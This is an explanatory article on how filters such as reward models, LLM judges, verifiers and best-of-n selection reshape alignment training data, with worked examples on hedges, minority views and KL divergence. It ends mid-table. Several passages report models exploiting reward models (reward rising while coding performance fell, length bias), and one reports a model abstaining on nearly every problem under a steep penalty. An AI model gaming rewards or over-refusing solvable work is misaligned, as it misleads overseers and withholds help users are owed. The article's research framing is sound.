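# How filtering models reshape alignment training data

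## What does it mean to filter alignment data with a model?

Language models are trained in two broad stages. Pre-training teaches a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, and post-training shapes how it behaves with users, including whether it follows instructions, refuses dangerous requests, admits doubt or takes sides in politics. Alignment data is the material used in post-training. Paid annotators wrote much of it in the early years, but developers now often have a language model write many candidate answers to each prompt, use a filter to select some of them, and train on those. The filter may be another model or an automatic check of correctness, and what it selects helps determine which habits the next model learns.

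### One prompt through the pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual procedure, rejection sampling. The developer chooses prompts and a filter, samples several answers to each prompt, keeps the answers that score best, and fine-tunes a model on them. The name comes from statistics, where it means sampling from a distribution that is easy to sample from and discarding some of the samples so that the rest resemble samples from a harder one.

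Suppose a prompt asks when the Library of Alexandria burned down, and the model answers eight times. Three answers give 48 BC without qualification. Two give the same date but add that ancient accounts disagree. Two give a year that no historian would defend. One explains that the library declined over centuries and was not ended by a single fire. These eight answers are the candidate pool. The filter scores them, and the developer keeps the top two, both of which happen to give 48 BC without qualification.

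The filter removed the two wrong answers, as intended, but it also removed the two hedged answers and the unusual one, which was arguably the best of the eight. Hedges (wording that expresses uncertainty) appeared in a quarter of the pool and none of the kept data, a selection shift of minus 25 percentage points. The direction of the shift depends on what the filter scores highly. A filter that favored caution would have kept the two hedged answers.

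The developer then applies supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the model to make each word of the kept answers more probable. The process can stop there, or the updated model can generate the next pool of answers. A closely related method, *best-of-n*, samples n answers and gives the user the top-scoring one without changing the model.

Which answers are kept depends on the selection rule as well as the scores. Lambert works through a table of five prompts with four scored answers each. Taking the best answer to each prompt keeps all five prompts in the training data. Taking the five best answers overall keeps two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth, whose best answer scored only 0.6. The second rule therefore removes the fifth prompt without anyone having decided to remove it.

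### What each kind of filter can detect

A *reward model* takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number. It is trained on pairs of answers in which the better one is labeled. It scores answers without a reference answer, so any feature more common in the preferred answers can raise the score, whether that is accuracy, length or a confident tone. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese developer DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1, describes a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 pairs judged by an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. To limit length bias, DeepSeek kept the preferred and rejected answers comparable in length across the dataset. Even so, when DeepSeek trained a model against this reward, the reward rose while performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final training stage.

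An *LLM judge* is a general-purpose language model with grading instructions. The instructions can include a reference answer, which a reward model lacks. DeepSeek used DeepSeek-V3 to mark R1's answers correct or incorrect against a reference when simple rules could not grade them. Often there is no reference, as in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, where a judge scores open-ended chat answers from 0 to 1 on general quality alone. Judges have known biases. The Olmo team found that its judge tended to prefer longer answers, and DeepSeek ran each comparison four times with the answers in random order because position affects the verdict.

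A *verifier* checks correctness mechanically. Olmo 3's mathematics verifier uses algebra software to compare the final answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0, while its code verifier runs tests. These checks are hard to influence with a pleasing style, but they cover very little. A response passes even if its reasoning reached the right number by luck, and hedges in the surrounding prose don't affect its score. No such check exists for a poem or for advice about a divorce.

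Verifiers can also depend on models. GPT-4.1 wrote the tests that filtered one of Olmo 3's large sets of coding answers, and DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote candidate tests for R1's programming problems. Tests can also be poor. *Arctic-SWE* (2026), a study of training coding agents, used an LLM judge to review tasks that had already passed the usual test validation. The judge rejected 30.0% of them because their checks were too loose.

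### Answers, prompts and pairs

Developers use "filtering" for three different operations, and the differences matter for what goes missing.

*Choosing among answers to one prompt* changes how the model responds to a given question. Correctness rarely settles the choice because several candidates may be correct, so a tie-break is needed. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions about weather data, keeps at most two fully correct attempts per question and prefers those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. A long, careful attempt can therefore be discarded in favor of a shorter one, even though both passed the verifier.

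*Dropping whole prompts* changes which questions the model practises on. *SlimSearcher* (2026), a paper on web-searching agents, runs each query four times and discards queries that the agent always or never solves. It then chooses among the correct answers, favouring those that use the fewest tool calls and the least text. The Olmo team removed prompts that its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model already solved more than 62.5% of the time, or at least six times in eight attempts. This is meant to make training more efficient, because a model has little left to learn from prompts it nearly always solves. A filter can also remove a prompt by accident if it rejects every candidate answer, which is most likely to happen with hard questions.

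*Dropping preference pairs* affects training that learns from comparisons, such as fitting a reward model or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. DeepSeek kept only pairs whose scores differed by more than 1, which excluded near-ties from its reward model's training data. The Olmo team found that in a fifth of its GPT-judged pairs, the preferred answer was longer by about 540 tokens (word fragments) or more, so for chat it kept only pairs whose answers were within 100 tokens of each other in length. Dropping a pair removes one comparison and leaves the SFT data unchanged.

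### How training uses what survives

Filtered fine-tuning is SFT on only the answers the filter keeps. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) write its objective as a sum over positively rewarded answers, so rejected answers have weight zero. Reinforcement learning (RL) samples answers from the current model and raises or lowers their probability according to reward, so the model also learns from bad answers. Leaving out the failures makes training stable, but Le Roux and colleagues point out that hard problems may yield few successes to learn from, and that the model stays close to the distribution that produced the candidates until someone samples new ones.

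Answers are *on-policy* when they come from the current version of the model being trained. Filtered fine-tuning can be on-policy. *WHALE* (2026), for example, uses a version that samples from the current model, keeps the answers a verifier accepts, trains on them, updates the sampler and repeats. RL is often partly off-policy, because it learns from answers that a slightly older copy of the model wrote. A fair comparison of the two methods has to separate the effect of training on older answers from the effect of ignoring failed ones.

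*KL divergence* measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question half the time before training and nine times in ten afterwards. The divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if the distribution hadn't changed. Some RL recipes penalise this divergence to keep the model near its starting point. DeepSeek used a small penalty for R1, while the Olmo team used none.

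*Diversity* is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sample 16 answers per prompt and measure, among other things, the average distance between the answers' meanings. Wording needs a separate measure because differently worded answers can say much the same thing.

*Calibration* is the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. If training removes the model's hedges without changing its error rate, the model becomes overconfident. *Value drift* is a change during training, intended or not, in the stances or behavioural tendencies that a model shows, such as becoming more likely to agree with a mistaken user.

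### A short history

Training a model on its own best outputs predates the current reasoning models by several years. STaR (2022) had a model write out its reasoning, kept the attempts that ended in the right answer, trained the model on them and repeated the cycle. Le Roux and colleagues group STaR with the later methods ReST and ReST-EM, which also filter model-written data before training on it.

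Anthropic's Constitutional AI, also from 2022, extended the idea from arithmetic to behaviour by having the model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. Meta used rejection sampling with reward models in training Llama 2 (2023), a widely used chat model. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) lists iterative rejection sampling or best-of-n selection in the post-training of Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5. Lambert nonetheless ranks rejection sampling among the least documented methods in the field, with no standard implementation.

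People still check some of the data. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used rejection sampling on answers from specialised expert models, but had human annotators check the data for creative writing, role-play and simple questions.

### Where developers put their filters now

R1's recipe alternates between RL and filtered fine-tuning. After a first round of RL on reasoning, DeepSeek sampled several answers per prompt from the resulting model and kept only the correct ones. It also removed reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs, so it filtered for style as well as correctness. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 more on writing, factual questions and other topics. It fine-tuned its base model on the combined set and then ran a second round of RL. DeepSeek also trained six smaller models on the same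 800,000 examples, so one set of filtering decisions affected seven models. Other developers copied the design, including Alibaba for its larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi for MiMo 7B, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Olmo 3's main recipe applies SFT, then DPO, then RL, with filters before or within each stage. For one large coding set, the team sampled up to 16 answers per prompt from another developer's model and kept those that passed the tests. Chat answers had no reference to match, so the team filtered them with cruder rules, such as those against repetition and mentions of other AI developers. One rule removed reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. Because the team wrote down this deliberate filter on values, it is easier to inspect than a reward model's unwritten preferences.

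The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence describes a different order in *K2-Horizon* (2026), its report on six fully open models. Post-training for the largest model begins with RL. The team trains five specialists in areas such as search and scientific reasoning, using a verifier's score for the outcome of each attempt as the reward. It then merges the specialists into one model, tests that model for remaining gaps, and finishes with SFT on demonstrations that target them.

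Developers often don't report how much their filters discard. For R1's 800,000 examples, DeepSeek reports how many it kept but not how many it rejected. Where figures exist, the losses are large, and they depend on the model writing the answers as well as on the filter. In *Zephyrus-R1*, 31.7% of a 4-billion-parameter model's attempts earned full marks and used the required tool, compared with 55.0% for a 27-billion-parameter model. Keeping at most two attempts per question then reduced the set further.

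A filter can remove some kinds of answers more than others, and its pass rate doesn't show which. *CacheRL* (2026), on agents that call software tools, is one of the few papers that show this. GPT-5 judged 1,527 trajectories (records of an agent's steps through a task) and passed 673, or 44%. Those that passed averaged 1.5 tool calls, compared with 8.1 in the project's original training data, and a model trained only on them called tools 52% of the time instead of 83%. The judge was not the only cause, since the developers had already limited the pool to trajectories with at most five calls. Mixing the original data back in restored the variety of tool use and kept the gain in answer quality.

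Hedges, minority opinions and unusual but valid answers are harder to count than tool calls, and recipes like these seldom report them. The first question for this reference is therefore what a filter removes besides errors. Lambert suggests a useful control, which is to train a second model on answers picked at random from the same pool, so that any difference between the two models is due to the filter. The second question is how a model trained on filtered answers compares with one trained by RL in diversity, calibration and value drift. Answering it requires experiments that separate the two kinds of training, because R1 and the main Olmo 3 models each went through both.

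## How does filtering change the distribution a model learns from?

A filter adds nothing to the candidate pool. It only changes how common each answer is in the training data, so a single formula can describe its effect. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the generating model writes answer y, and let w(y) be the probability that the filter keeps that answer once it is in the pool. The kept answers then follow the distribution

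q(y) = p(y) w(y) / E_p[w]

Here E_p[w] is the average of w over the pool, which is the pass rate. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. Answers become more common if they pass more often than average and rarer if they pass less often. An answer the model never writes has p(y) = 0 and stays at zero under any filter.

### The selection shift of a trait

To follow one trait, let a(y) be 1 if an answer has it and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's share of the pool is E_p[a]. Its share of the kept data is E_q[a], which the formula above turns into E_p[wa] / E_p[w]. Subtracting the old share from the new one gives the selection shift:

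E_q[a] − E_p[a] = (E_p[wa] − E_p[w] E_p[a]) / E_p[w] = Cov_p(w, a) / E_p[w]

The covariance Cov_p(w, a) is positive when answers with the trait pass more often than answers without it, and negative when they pass less often. A trait therefore becomes rarer exactly when it correlates negatively with acceptance. George Price derived the same identity in evolutionary biology, where an organism's number of offspring takes the place of w.

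If a filter keeps 40% of the 300 hedged answers in a pool of 1,000 and 60% of the 700 direct ones, 120 hedged and 420 direct answers remain. The hedged share falls from 30% to 22.2% (120 of 540). The identity gives the same shift, since the covariance is 0.12 − 0.54 × 0.30 = −0.042, and dividing it by the pass rate of 0.54 gives −7.8 percentage points.

In this example, the share of hedged answers left after filtering depends only on the ratio of the two pass rates. A much stricter filter that kept 4% of hedged answers and 6% of direct ones would also leave the share at 22.2%. A filter that kept 54% of each group would pass as many answers as the original filter but leave the share at 30%.

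The correlation can arise even if the filter doesn't respond to the trait. Suppose the filter is a verifier, and the model is right in 60% of its direct answers but only 40% of its hedged ones, because it hedges more when it is unsure. Keeping every correct answer then produces the figures above, even though the verifier doesn't check wording. To distinguish this case from a filter that penalises hedges, a researcher has to compare hedged and direct answers that are equally correct.

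A filter can also shift the distribution by passing answers to some prompts more often than others. Suppose an easy question and a hard question each have 100 answers, of which 10 are hedged for the easy question and 50 for the hard one. If the filter passes 90% of the easy question's answers and 10% of the hard one's, regardless of hedging, it keeps 9 hedged answers to the easy question and 5 to the hard one. Hedged answers fall from 30% of the pool to 14% of the kept data. Keeping an equal number of answers per prompt would avoid this.

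A study can also miss a change by measuring the wrong trait. Suppose a pool holds equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning answers to a political question, scored −1, 0 and +1, and the filter keeps centrist answers at four times the rate of the others. The average stance is 0 before and after filtering, and stance has zero covariance with acceptance, but centrist answers grow from one third of the data to two thirds. A study would detect the loss of non-centrist answers only by counting them directly.

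### What best-of-n keeps

In best-of-n, an answer's survival depends on its competitors as well as its own score. Let F(s) be the fraction of the pool that scores below s, so that F is 0.5 for a median answer and close to 1 for one near the top. Assume for now that scores are continuous and ties never happen. A candidate with score s survives if the other n − 1 candidates all score lower, which has probability F(s)^(n−1). That is its w. One candidate in n survives, so the pass rate is 1/n, and the reweighting formula becomes

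q(y) = n F(s)^(n−1) p(y)

If a filter keeps the highest-scoring of n candidates, the kept answer comes from the lower half of the pool only when all n candidates do, so the lower half makes up (1/2)^n of the kept answers. The top tenth makes up 1 − 0.9^n, because the kept answer comes from it unless all n candidates fall below it. For n = 8, the lower half makes up 0.4% of the kept answers and the top tenth 57%.

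Filtering makes middling answers rarer, as well as bad ones. When the filter keeps the best of n = 8 answers, a median answer has a weight of 8 × (1/2)^7, or 1/16, so it becomes sixteen times rarer even though it is better than half the pool. Only answers above about the 74th percentile become more common. If the answers with a particular trait are usually middling, that trait can nearly vanish from the kept data.

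Researchers usually summarise best-of-n with two numbers. The *win rate* is the chance that a kept answer outscores a fresh answer from the original model. Picture n + 1 draws from the model, with n going to best-of-n and one held back. The held-back answer is the best of them all with probability 1/(n + 1), so best-of-n wins with probability n/(n + 1). The other number is the KL divergence of q from p, which averages ln(q/p) over the kept answers. Here q/p is n F^(n−1), so the average is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln F among the winners. That last average works out at −1/n, which gives

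KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

| n | Kept answers from the lower half | Kept answers from the top tenth | Win rate | KL by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 19% | 66.7% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 6.3% | 34% | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.4% | 57% | 88.9% | 1.20 |
| 16 | 0.002% | 81% | 94.1% | 1.84 |

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that the KL formula, which papers had quoted as exact for years, is only an upper bound, because a language model chooses among separate texts and can write the same one twice. The proof arranges the possible answers along a line from 0 to 1, from lowest score to highest, and gives each a segment as long as its probability. Sampling an answer is then the same as picking a random point and taking the answer whose segment contains it, and best-of-n takes the rightmost of n points. The formula measures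 how far this selection shifts the distribution of points. Some of that shift happens within a single segment, where it doesn't change the answer, so the divergence between the distributions of answers is smaller.

The gap between the formula and the true KL divergence depends on how likely the model was to produce the winning answer. If that probability is far below 1/n, repeats are rare and the formula is nearly right. If it is far above 1/n, the formula keeps growing with n while the true divergence levels off. When Beirami and colleagues tested Gemma 9B, a Google model, the formula was already a loose upper bound at n of about 20 for questions whose answers vary little, such as "What is the capital of France?" Published curves that plotted reward against the formula's KL therefore made best-of-n look worse than it is. The win rate n/(n + 1) is also only an upper bound when ties are possible.

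### The link to reinforcement learning

The RL that developers use for alignment often maximises the average reward minus a penalty, β times the KL divergence from the starting model. The distribution that does this best is also a reweighting of p:

q(y) ∝ p(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where r is the reward. A large β keeps the model near its starting point, and a small β lets the reward dominate. With no penalty at all, the optimum puts everything on the highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse. In the Bayesian reading, the starting model supplies the prior and the reward supplies the evidence that updates it.

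Best-of-n fits the same template because its weight, F^(n−1), equals exp((n − 1) ln F), the RL solution for a reward of ln F and a penalty of β = 1/(n − 1). *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2025) derives this equivalence, with a small correction for repeated answers. Filtering with best-of-8 has the same target as RL with β = 1/7 if the RL reward is the logarithm of an answer's rank in the pool. The logarithm makes the penalty for bad answers much steeper than the bonus for good ones, so moving from the 1st percentile to the 2nd adds as much reward as moving from the 50th to the 100th.

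*BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) reaches a similar result by deriving the distribution with the highest win rate for a given KL divergence. An answer at rank F beats a random draw from the original model with probability F, so the win rate is the average of F. Maximising it under a KL penalty is KL-regularised RL with F as the reward, and the solution is proportional to p exp(cF), where c sets how strongly the distribution favours high-ranked answers. Best-of-n gives a slightly different distribution, but its win rate is less than one percentage point below the optimum at n = 2, where the gap is largest, and less than a tenth of a point below it at n = 8.

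The equivalence holds for RL on *ranks*, but most RL uses the raw score. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) describes a case where best-of-n and RL on the raw reward coincide exactly. It requires F to be a suitably shifted exponential function of the reward, so that ln F increases linearly with the reward. Elsewhere the match is approximate. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) shows that, under strong assumptions, best-of-n behaves like RL on the raw score with an effective β that shrinks as n grows. Similar performance also doesn't guarantee similar data. In a three-answer example, Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n and the win-rate optimum had nearly identical trade-offs between win rate and KL, but their distributions could look very different.

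Whether a filter should discard the size of score differences depends on what the scores mean. Preference data only record which of two answers people chose, so Gui and colleagues argue that a reward model's scale is partly arbitrary and that ranks are safer to optimise. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that using ranks also makes a filter harder to exploit, since an extremely high score counts for no more than first place. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that best-of-n is optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor, but statistically suboptimal for expected reward. Win rate counts narrow and large wins equally, which is harmless when the narrow loser is a slightly worse answer to a factual question, but matters a good deal when it is the view of 40% of readers.

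### When readers split 60 to 40

Suppose a question has two reasonable answers, A and B. The model writes each half the time, and 60% of readers prefer A. The filter has learned the majority preference, so it always scores A higher. If it keeps the highest-scoring of eight candidates for each prompt (best-of-8), B is kept only when all eight are B. This happens once in 256 prompts, so B falls from 50% of the candidates to 0.4% of the kept data. B's share would be the same if 95% of readers preferred A, because the filter would rank the answers the same way.

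The size of the majority matters when RL uses the raw reward. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a reader prefers A is e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)). A 60–40 split corresponds to a reward gap of ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The RL solution then gives B a share of 1 / (1 + 1.5^(1/β)).

| Method | B's share if readers split 60–40 | B's share if readers split 95–5 |
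|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50% | 50% |
| RL, β = 1 | 40% | 5% |
| RL, β = 0.1 | 1.7% | practically 0 |
| Best-of-8 | 0.4% | 0.4% |

At β = 1, the trained model reproduces the readers' split. At β = 0.1, it nearly eliminates B in the 60–40 case, and in the 95–5 case it leaves far less of B than best-of-8 does. RL would match best-of-8's 0.4% in the 60–40 case at a β of about 0.07. So RL does not inherently preserve a minority's share better than filtering does. Developers who use a weak penalty, or none, are far from the β = 1 setting that preserves proportions.

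Even β = 1 preserves readers' proportions only if the starting model gives both responses equal probability. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that KL-regularised RL at this setting multiplies the odds from readers' preferences by the starting model's odds. If the model initially writes B 10% of the time and 40% of readers prefer B, the odds of A over B after training are 9 × 1.5 = 13.5 to 1, so the model writes B only 6.9% of the time. In tests on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two small open models, one of two sampled responses usually had nearly all of the pair's starting probability, while the reward model's preferences were more even. Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length explain much of this, because each added word lowers a text's probability.

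The proposed remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for variety, so that the optimal model reproduces the split in readers' preferences, whatever the starting model. The plain version failed on OPT-1.3B because it rewarded meaningless text along with sensible variety. A restricted version, which applies the bonus only to text that is likely under the starting model, cut a measure of mismatch with the reward model's preferences from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT, but much of the mismatch remained.

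The two-answer case also shows that KL divergence is a poor measure of whether a minority answer survives. The formula gives 1.20 for best-of-8, but the actual divergence here is ln 2 minus the entropy of a 1-in-256 event, or about 0.67. Removing B altogether would raise it only to ln 2, about 0.69, so a developer watching the KL would see almost no difference. When answers are long, every exact text is improbable, so the divergence between texts is close to 1.20, while the divergence between stances is still 0.67. A KL estimate over texts doesn't separate a change of stance from a change of phrasing.

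### Thresholds and softer selection

A hard threshold keeps every answer that scores above some cut-off. If a fraction v of the pool passes, each passing answer gets a weight of 1/v and every other answer gets zero. Beirami and colleagues show that the KL divergence is then ln(1/v) and the win rate is 1 − v/2. Best-of-n, a threshold and an exponential weighting of ranks can all produce the same KL divergence, which makes their other effects easy to compare. Best-of-8 has a KL divergence of 1.20, which a threshold matches by keeping the top 30% and an exponential weighting, exp(cF), matches with c of about 9.

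| Rule, each with a KL of 1.20 | Kept answers from the lower half | Kept answers from the top tenth | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold at the top 30% | 0% | 33% | 85.0% |
| Best-of-8 | 0.4% | 57% | 88.9% |
| Exponential weight on rank | 1.1% | 60% | 89.0% |

The threshold removes the lower 70% of the pool entirely, whereas best-of-8 still draws 5.8% of its data from there. The threshold also keeps the passing answers in their original proportions, while best-of-8 favours the highest-scoring ones. For the same amount of sampling, a threshold raises the score more. Keeping the top eighth of the pool takes an average of eight samples per kept answer, the same as best-of-8, and the kept answers win 93.8% of the time, at a KL of 2.08.

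A verifier applies a threshold on correctness, so keeping everything that passes preserves the model's ratio between any two correct answers. The ratio changes only when a tie-break favours some correct answers over others, as with *Zephyrus-R1*'s preference for shorter attempts. KL-regularised RL with the same reward for every correct answer also preserves the ratio, so an imbalance of 99 to 1 remains 99 to 1. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) studies the target distributions of such training and finds that they tend to be concentrated in common settings, including when correct answers receive equal rewards.

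Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(score/λ). When λ is very small, this is ordinary best-of-n, and when λ is very large, it is a random pick from the candidates. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives bounds on how close the resulting distribution comes to the RL solution. Nobody can sample from that solution directly, because its normalising constant is a sum over every possible answer. Reweighting a handful of candidates avoids computing that sum, and *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) identifies the method as self-normalised importance sampling, a standard statistical technique.

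In the two-answer example, soft best-of-8 with λ = 1 leaves B with 41% of the data when readers split 60–40, and 6.7% when they split 95–5. These shares are close to the 40% and 5% that RL gives at β = 1. *ExpBoN* (2026) instead softens the choice by adding random noise to each score before taking the highest. It proves that no answer's probability can rise or fall by more than a factor of exp(Δ/λ), where Δ is the range of the scores. With a score gap of ln 1.5 and λ = 1, B keeps at least a third of the data however many candidates the developer samples, whereas ordinary best-of-n guarantees no minimum share.

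Noise in the filter can have the same effect by accident. The 0.4% figure depends on the filter always scoring A higher. If its scores for individual answers vary so much that A wins only 60% of comparisons with B, B can keep far more. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, a standard choice, taking the highest noisy score is mathematically identical to soft best-of-n, and B keeps 41%. A more consistent filter is usually better, but on questions where readers disagree, its consistency removes the minority answer.

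Softening can also preserve errors. If B is a factual error that 40% of readers believe, leaving it with 41% of the training data is a failure, and best-of-8 is the right choice. The weights cannot represent the difference between a mistake and a minority view. That information has to come from the scores, or from a developer who applies different rules to different kinds of prompt.

### What fine-tuning on the kept answers adds

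SFT trains a model π on the filtered distribution q by minimising the average of −ln π(y) over the kept answers. That average equals the KL divergence of q from π plus a constant that the model can't affect, so SFT is a fit by *forward KL*. This divergence becomes very large if π gives almost no probability to an answer that appears in the data, so SFT pushes the model to cover everything the filter kept, including rare answers. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, π would match q, so in principle the narrowing comes from the filter rather than from SFT.

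Real datasets are finite. If B makes up 0.4% of the kept distribution, there is about a two-in-three chance that 100 kept answers contain no B. In that case, the model may still write B occasionally because it did so before training, but nothing in the data supports it.

Models can also fall well short of q. Gui and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on best-of-8 answers for dialogue and summarisation and saw only marginal improvement over the starting model. They attribute this to wasted data, since the method discards seven of every eight samples. Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, likewise found that SFT on the winning samples gave a poor trade-off between reward and KL. Measuring how selection shifts the data therefore gives only a prediction of how the trained model will shift, and in these experiments the model shifted less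 than the data did.

Several methods try to get closer to the best-of-n distribution without sampling n answers for every user. BoNBoN uses both the best and the worst of the n answers. It applies SFT to the best answer and also trains the model to widen the gap in log-probability between the two, relative to the starting model. The theory gives a target of (n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) for the extra gap, about 18 for n = 8, so developers don't need to tune it. Training on the gap alone let the model lower the probability of both answers and drift towards very long ones. Adding the SFT term prevented this. The combined method reached high win rates with little change in length, while DPO settings with similar win rates nearly doubled the average response length.

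Variational best-of-n fits the same target by minimising *backward KL*, the divergence of π from q. This penalises the model for writing answers that are improbable under best-of-n, but much less for failing to cover all the probable ones. Training needs samples from the current model, so in practice it is a form of RL with log rank as the reward. BOND combines forward and backward KL. In a summarisation test, Sessa and colleagues found that an equal mixture came close to the best-of-n distribution by both measures, whereas pure forward KL lagged behind on reward. Their practical version repeatedly trains the model to imitate best-of-2 of a slowly moving copy of itself. This compounds the selection, since best-of-n applied to best-of-n is best-of-n². On Gemma 7B it achieved more reward for a given KL than standard RL at any of four penalty strengths.

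Comparisons of these methods disagree. BoNBoN was clearly ahead in its own paper, but not when Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. Of the settings that no other setting beat on both win rate and KL, 50% came from variational best-of-n, 42% from DPO, 4% from BoNBoN and 4% from ordinary RL. The tasks and models differed, and each team tested its own method.

In distillation, the target distribution is fixed, so the direction of the KL divergence matters only when the fit is imperfect. BoNBoN, BOND and variational best-of-n all have the best-of-n distribution as their target, so in the 60–40 example a perfect fit by any of them would leave B with 0.4%. In RL, changing the direction of the KL *penalty* changes the target distribution itself. Researchers often describe forward KL as "mass covering" and backward KL as "mode seeking", but GX-Chen and colleagues warn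 against using these labels to predict how the penalty will affect diversity.

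## Do filters remove hedged answers?

Many filters give hedged answers lower scores. When researchers show a reward model or an LLM judge the same answer with and without an expression of doubt, the direct version usually scores higher, and some reward models even score a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one. Yet *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment* (Zeng, Yang and Yang, 2026) reports slightly more hedging in selected training data than in the pool it came from. Both results can be true, because hedged answers in a real pool also differ from direct ones in other ways that can affect selection.

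### Which hedges are worth keeping

A hedge is *warranted* when the model's chance of being right is about as low as the wording suggests. "I think it's Canberra" is reasonable from a model that gets such questions right 60% of the time. If the model gets them right 99% of the time, the same hedge is *unwarranted* and leads readers to check the answer unnecessarily. An *abstention*, such as "I don't know", gives no answer.

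Readers act on hedges. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) showed people questions about obscure capital cities with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants chose to look it up about 90% of the time after a hedged opening, but relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time after a plain one, about as often as after an opening that claimed certainty. Readers therefore treat a plain statement much like a confident one, so a model that loses its warranted hedges will seem more certain to its users.

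However, filters can remove some hedges without losing useful information. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) reports that models rank uncertainty phrases fairly consistently across tasks but struggle to use different phrases for different levels of internal confidence. Larger models used the phrases more consistently but were no better at making this distinction. A training pool may therefore contain many hedges that give the reader little information.

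An ideal filter would keep warranted hedges and reject unwarranted ones, but a filter that grades one answer at a time can't distinguish them. If a model gets a question right half the time, a hedge is warranted in all its answers to that question, including the correct ones. Grading several sampled answers to the same question can show this. If four of eight are wrong, a hedge in any of the eight is warranted.

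The same reasoning applies to abstentions. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. A model that is right with probability p scores p − λ(1 − p) on average when it answers, so abstaining scores higher when λ is above p/(1 − p). With λ = 1, the model should abstain on any question it gets right less than half the time. The threshold differs between questions, and a single penalty can fail badly when the model doesn't learn to tell the questions apart. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes RL runs on school maths with a small model that was right 70% of the time, which puts the average threshold at 2.34. With λ at a quarter of that threshold, the model abstained on 1–3% of new problems. With λ at four times the threshold, it abstained on at least 99%, including every problem it had solved eight times out of eight before training.

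An ordinary verifier gives both abstentions and wrong answers a score of zero. As *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) points out, abstaining then has no advantage over a wrong guess, and fine-tuning on answers filtered for correctness discards every abstention. There may be few abstentions to discard, since the same paper reports that 11 frontier models almost never abstained when they were told the penalty for a wrong answer and invited to abstain, even when that penalty was 100 times the reward for a right answer.

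### The ranking and the test

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, propose how reward models capable of judging the task should rank answers. A correct, direct answer should score at least as high as a correct, hedged one, followed by a wrong, hedged answer and then a wrong, direct one. This ranking is sensible for grading, since an unsure wrong answer does less harm than a confident one.

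Choosing training data by the order can remove hedges that were warranted. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time and hedges half its answers, whether or not they are right. If a filter strictly follows the order and keeps the best of eight answers, it keeps a hedged answer only when none of the eight is both correct and direct, which happens 10% of the time. Hedged answers fall from 50% of the pool to 10% of the kept data, even though every answer to this question should have been hedged. This happens even when the filter makes no grading mistakes, because it grades with hindsight that the model won't have when it next answers.

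Real reward models depart from the order in a way that makes filters remove more hedged answers. Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions from four benchmarks covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. For each question, they compared a bare "The answer is …" with a version that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Both versions gave the same answer, so any difference in score came from the hedge.

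The table shows how often each model preferred the hedged version of a wrong answer, which should be at least half the time. It also shows how much hedging the correct answer reduced each model's accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one. The last column shows this drop after a correction described below.

| Reward model | Preferred the hedged wrong answer (range over benchmarks) | Accuracy drop, in percentage points | Drop after correction |
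|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.7–10.0% | 27.1 | 0.8 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 3.3–23.9% | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 1.8–10.3% | 30.6 | −1.5 |
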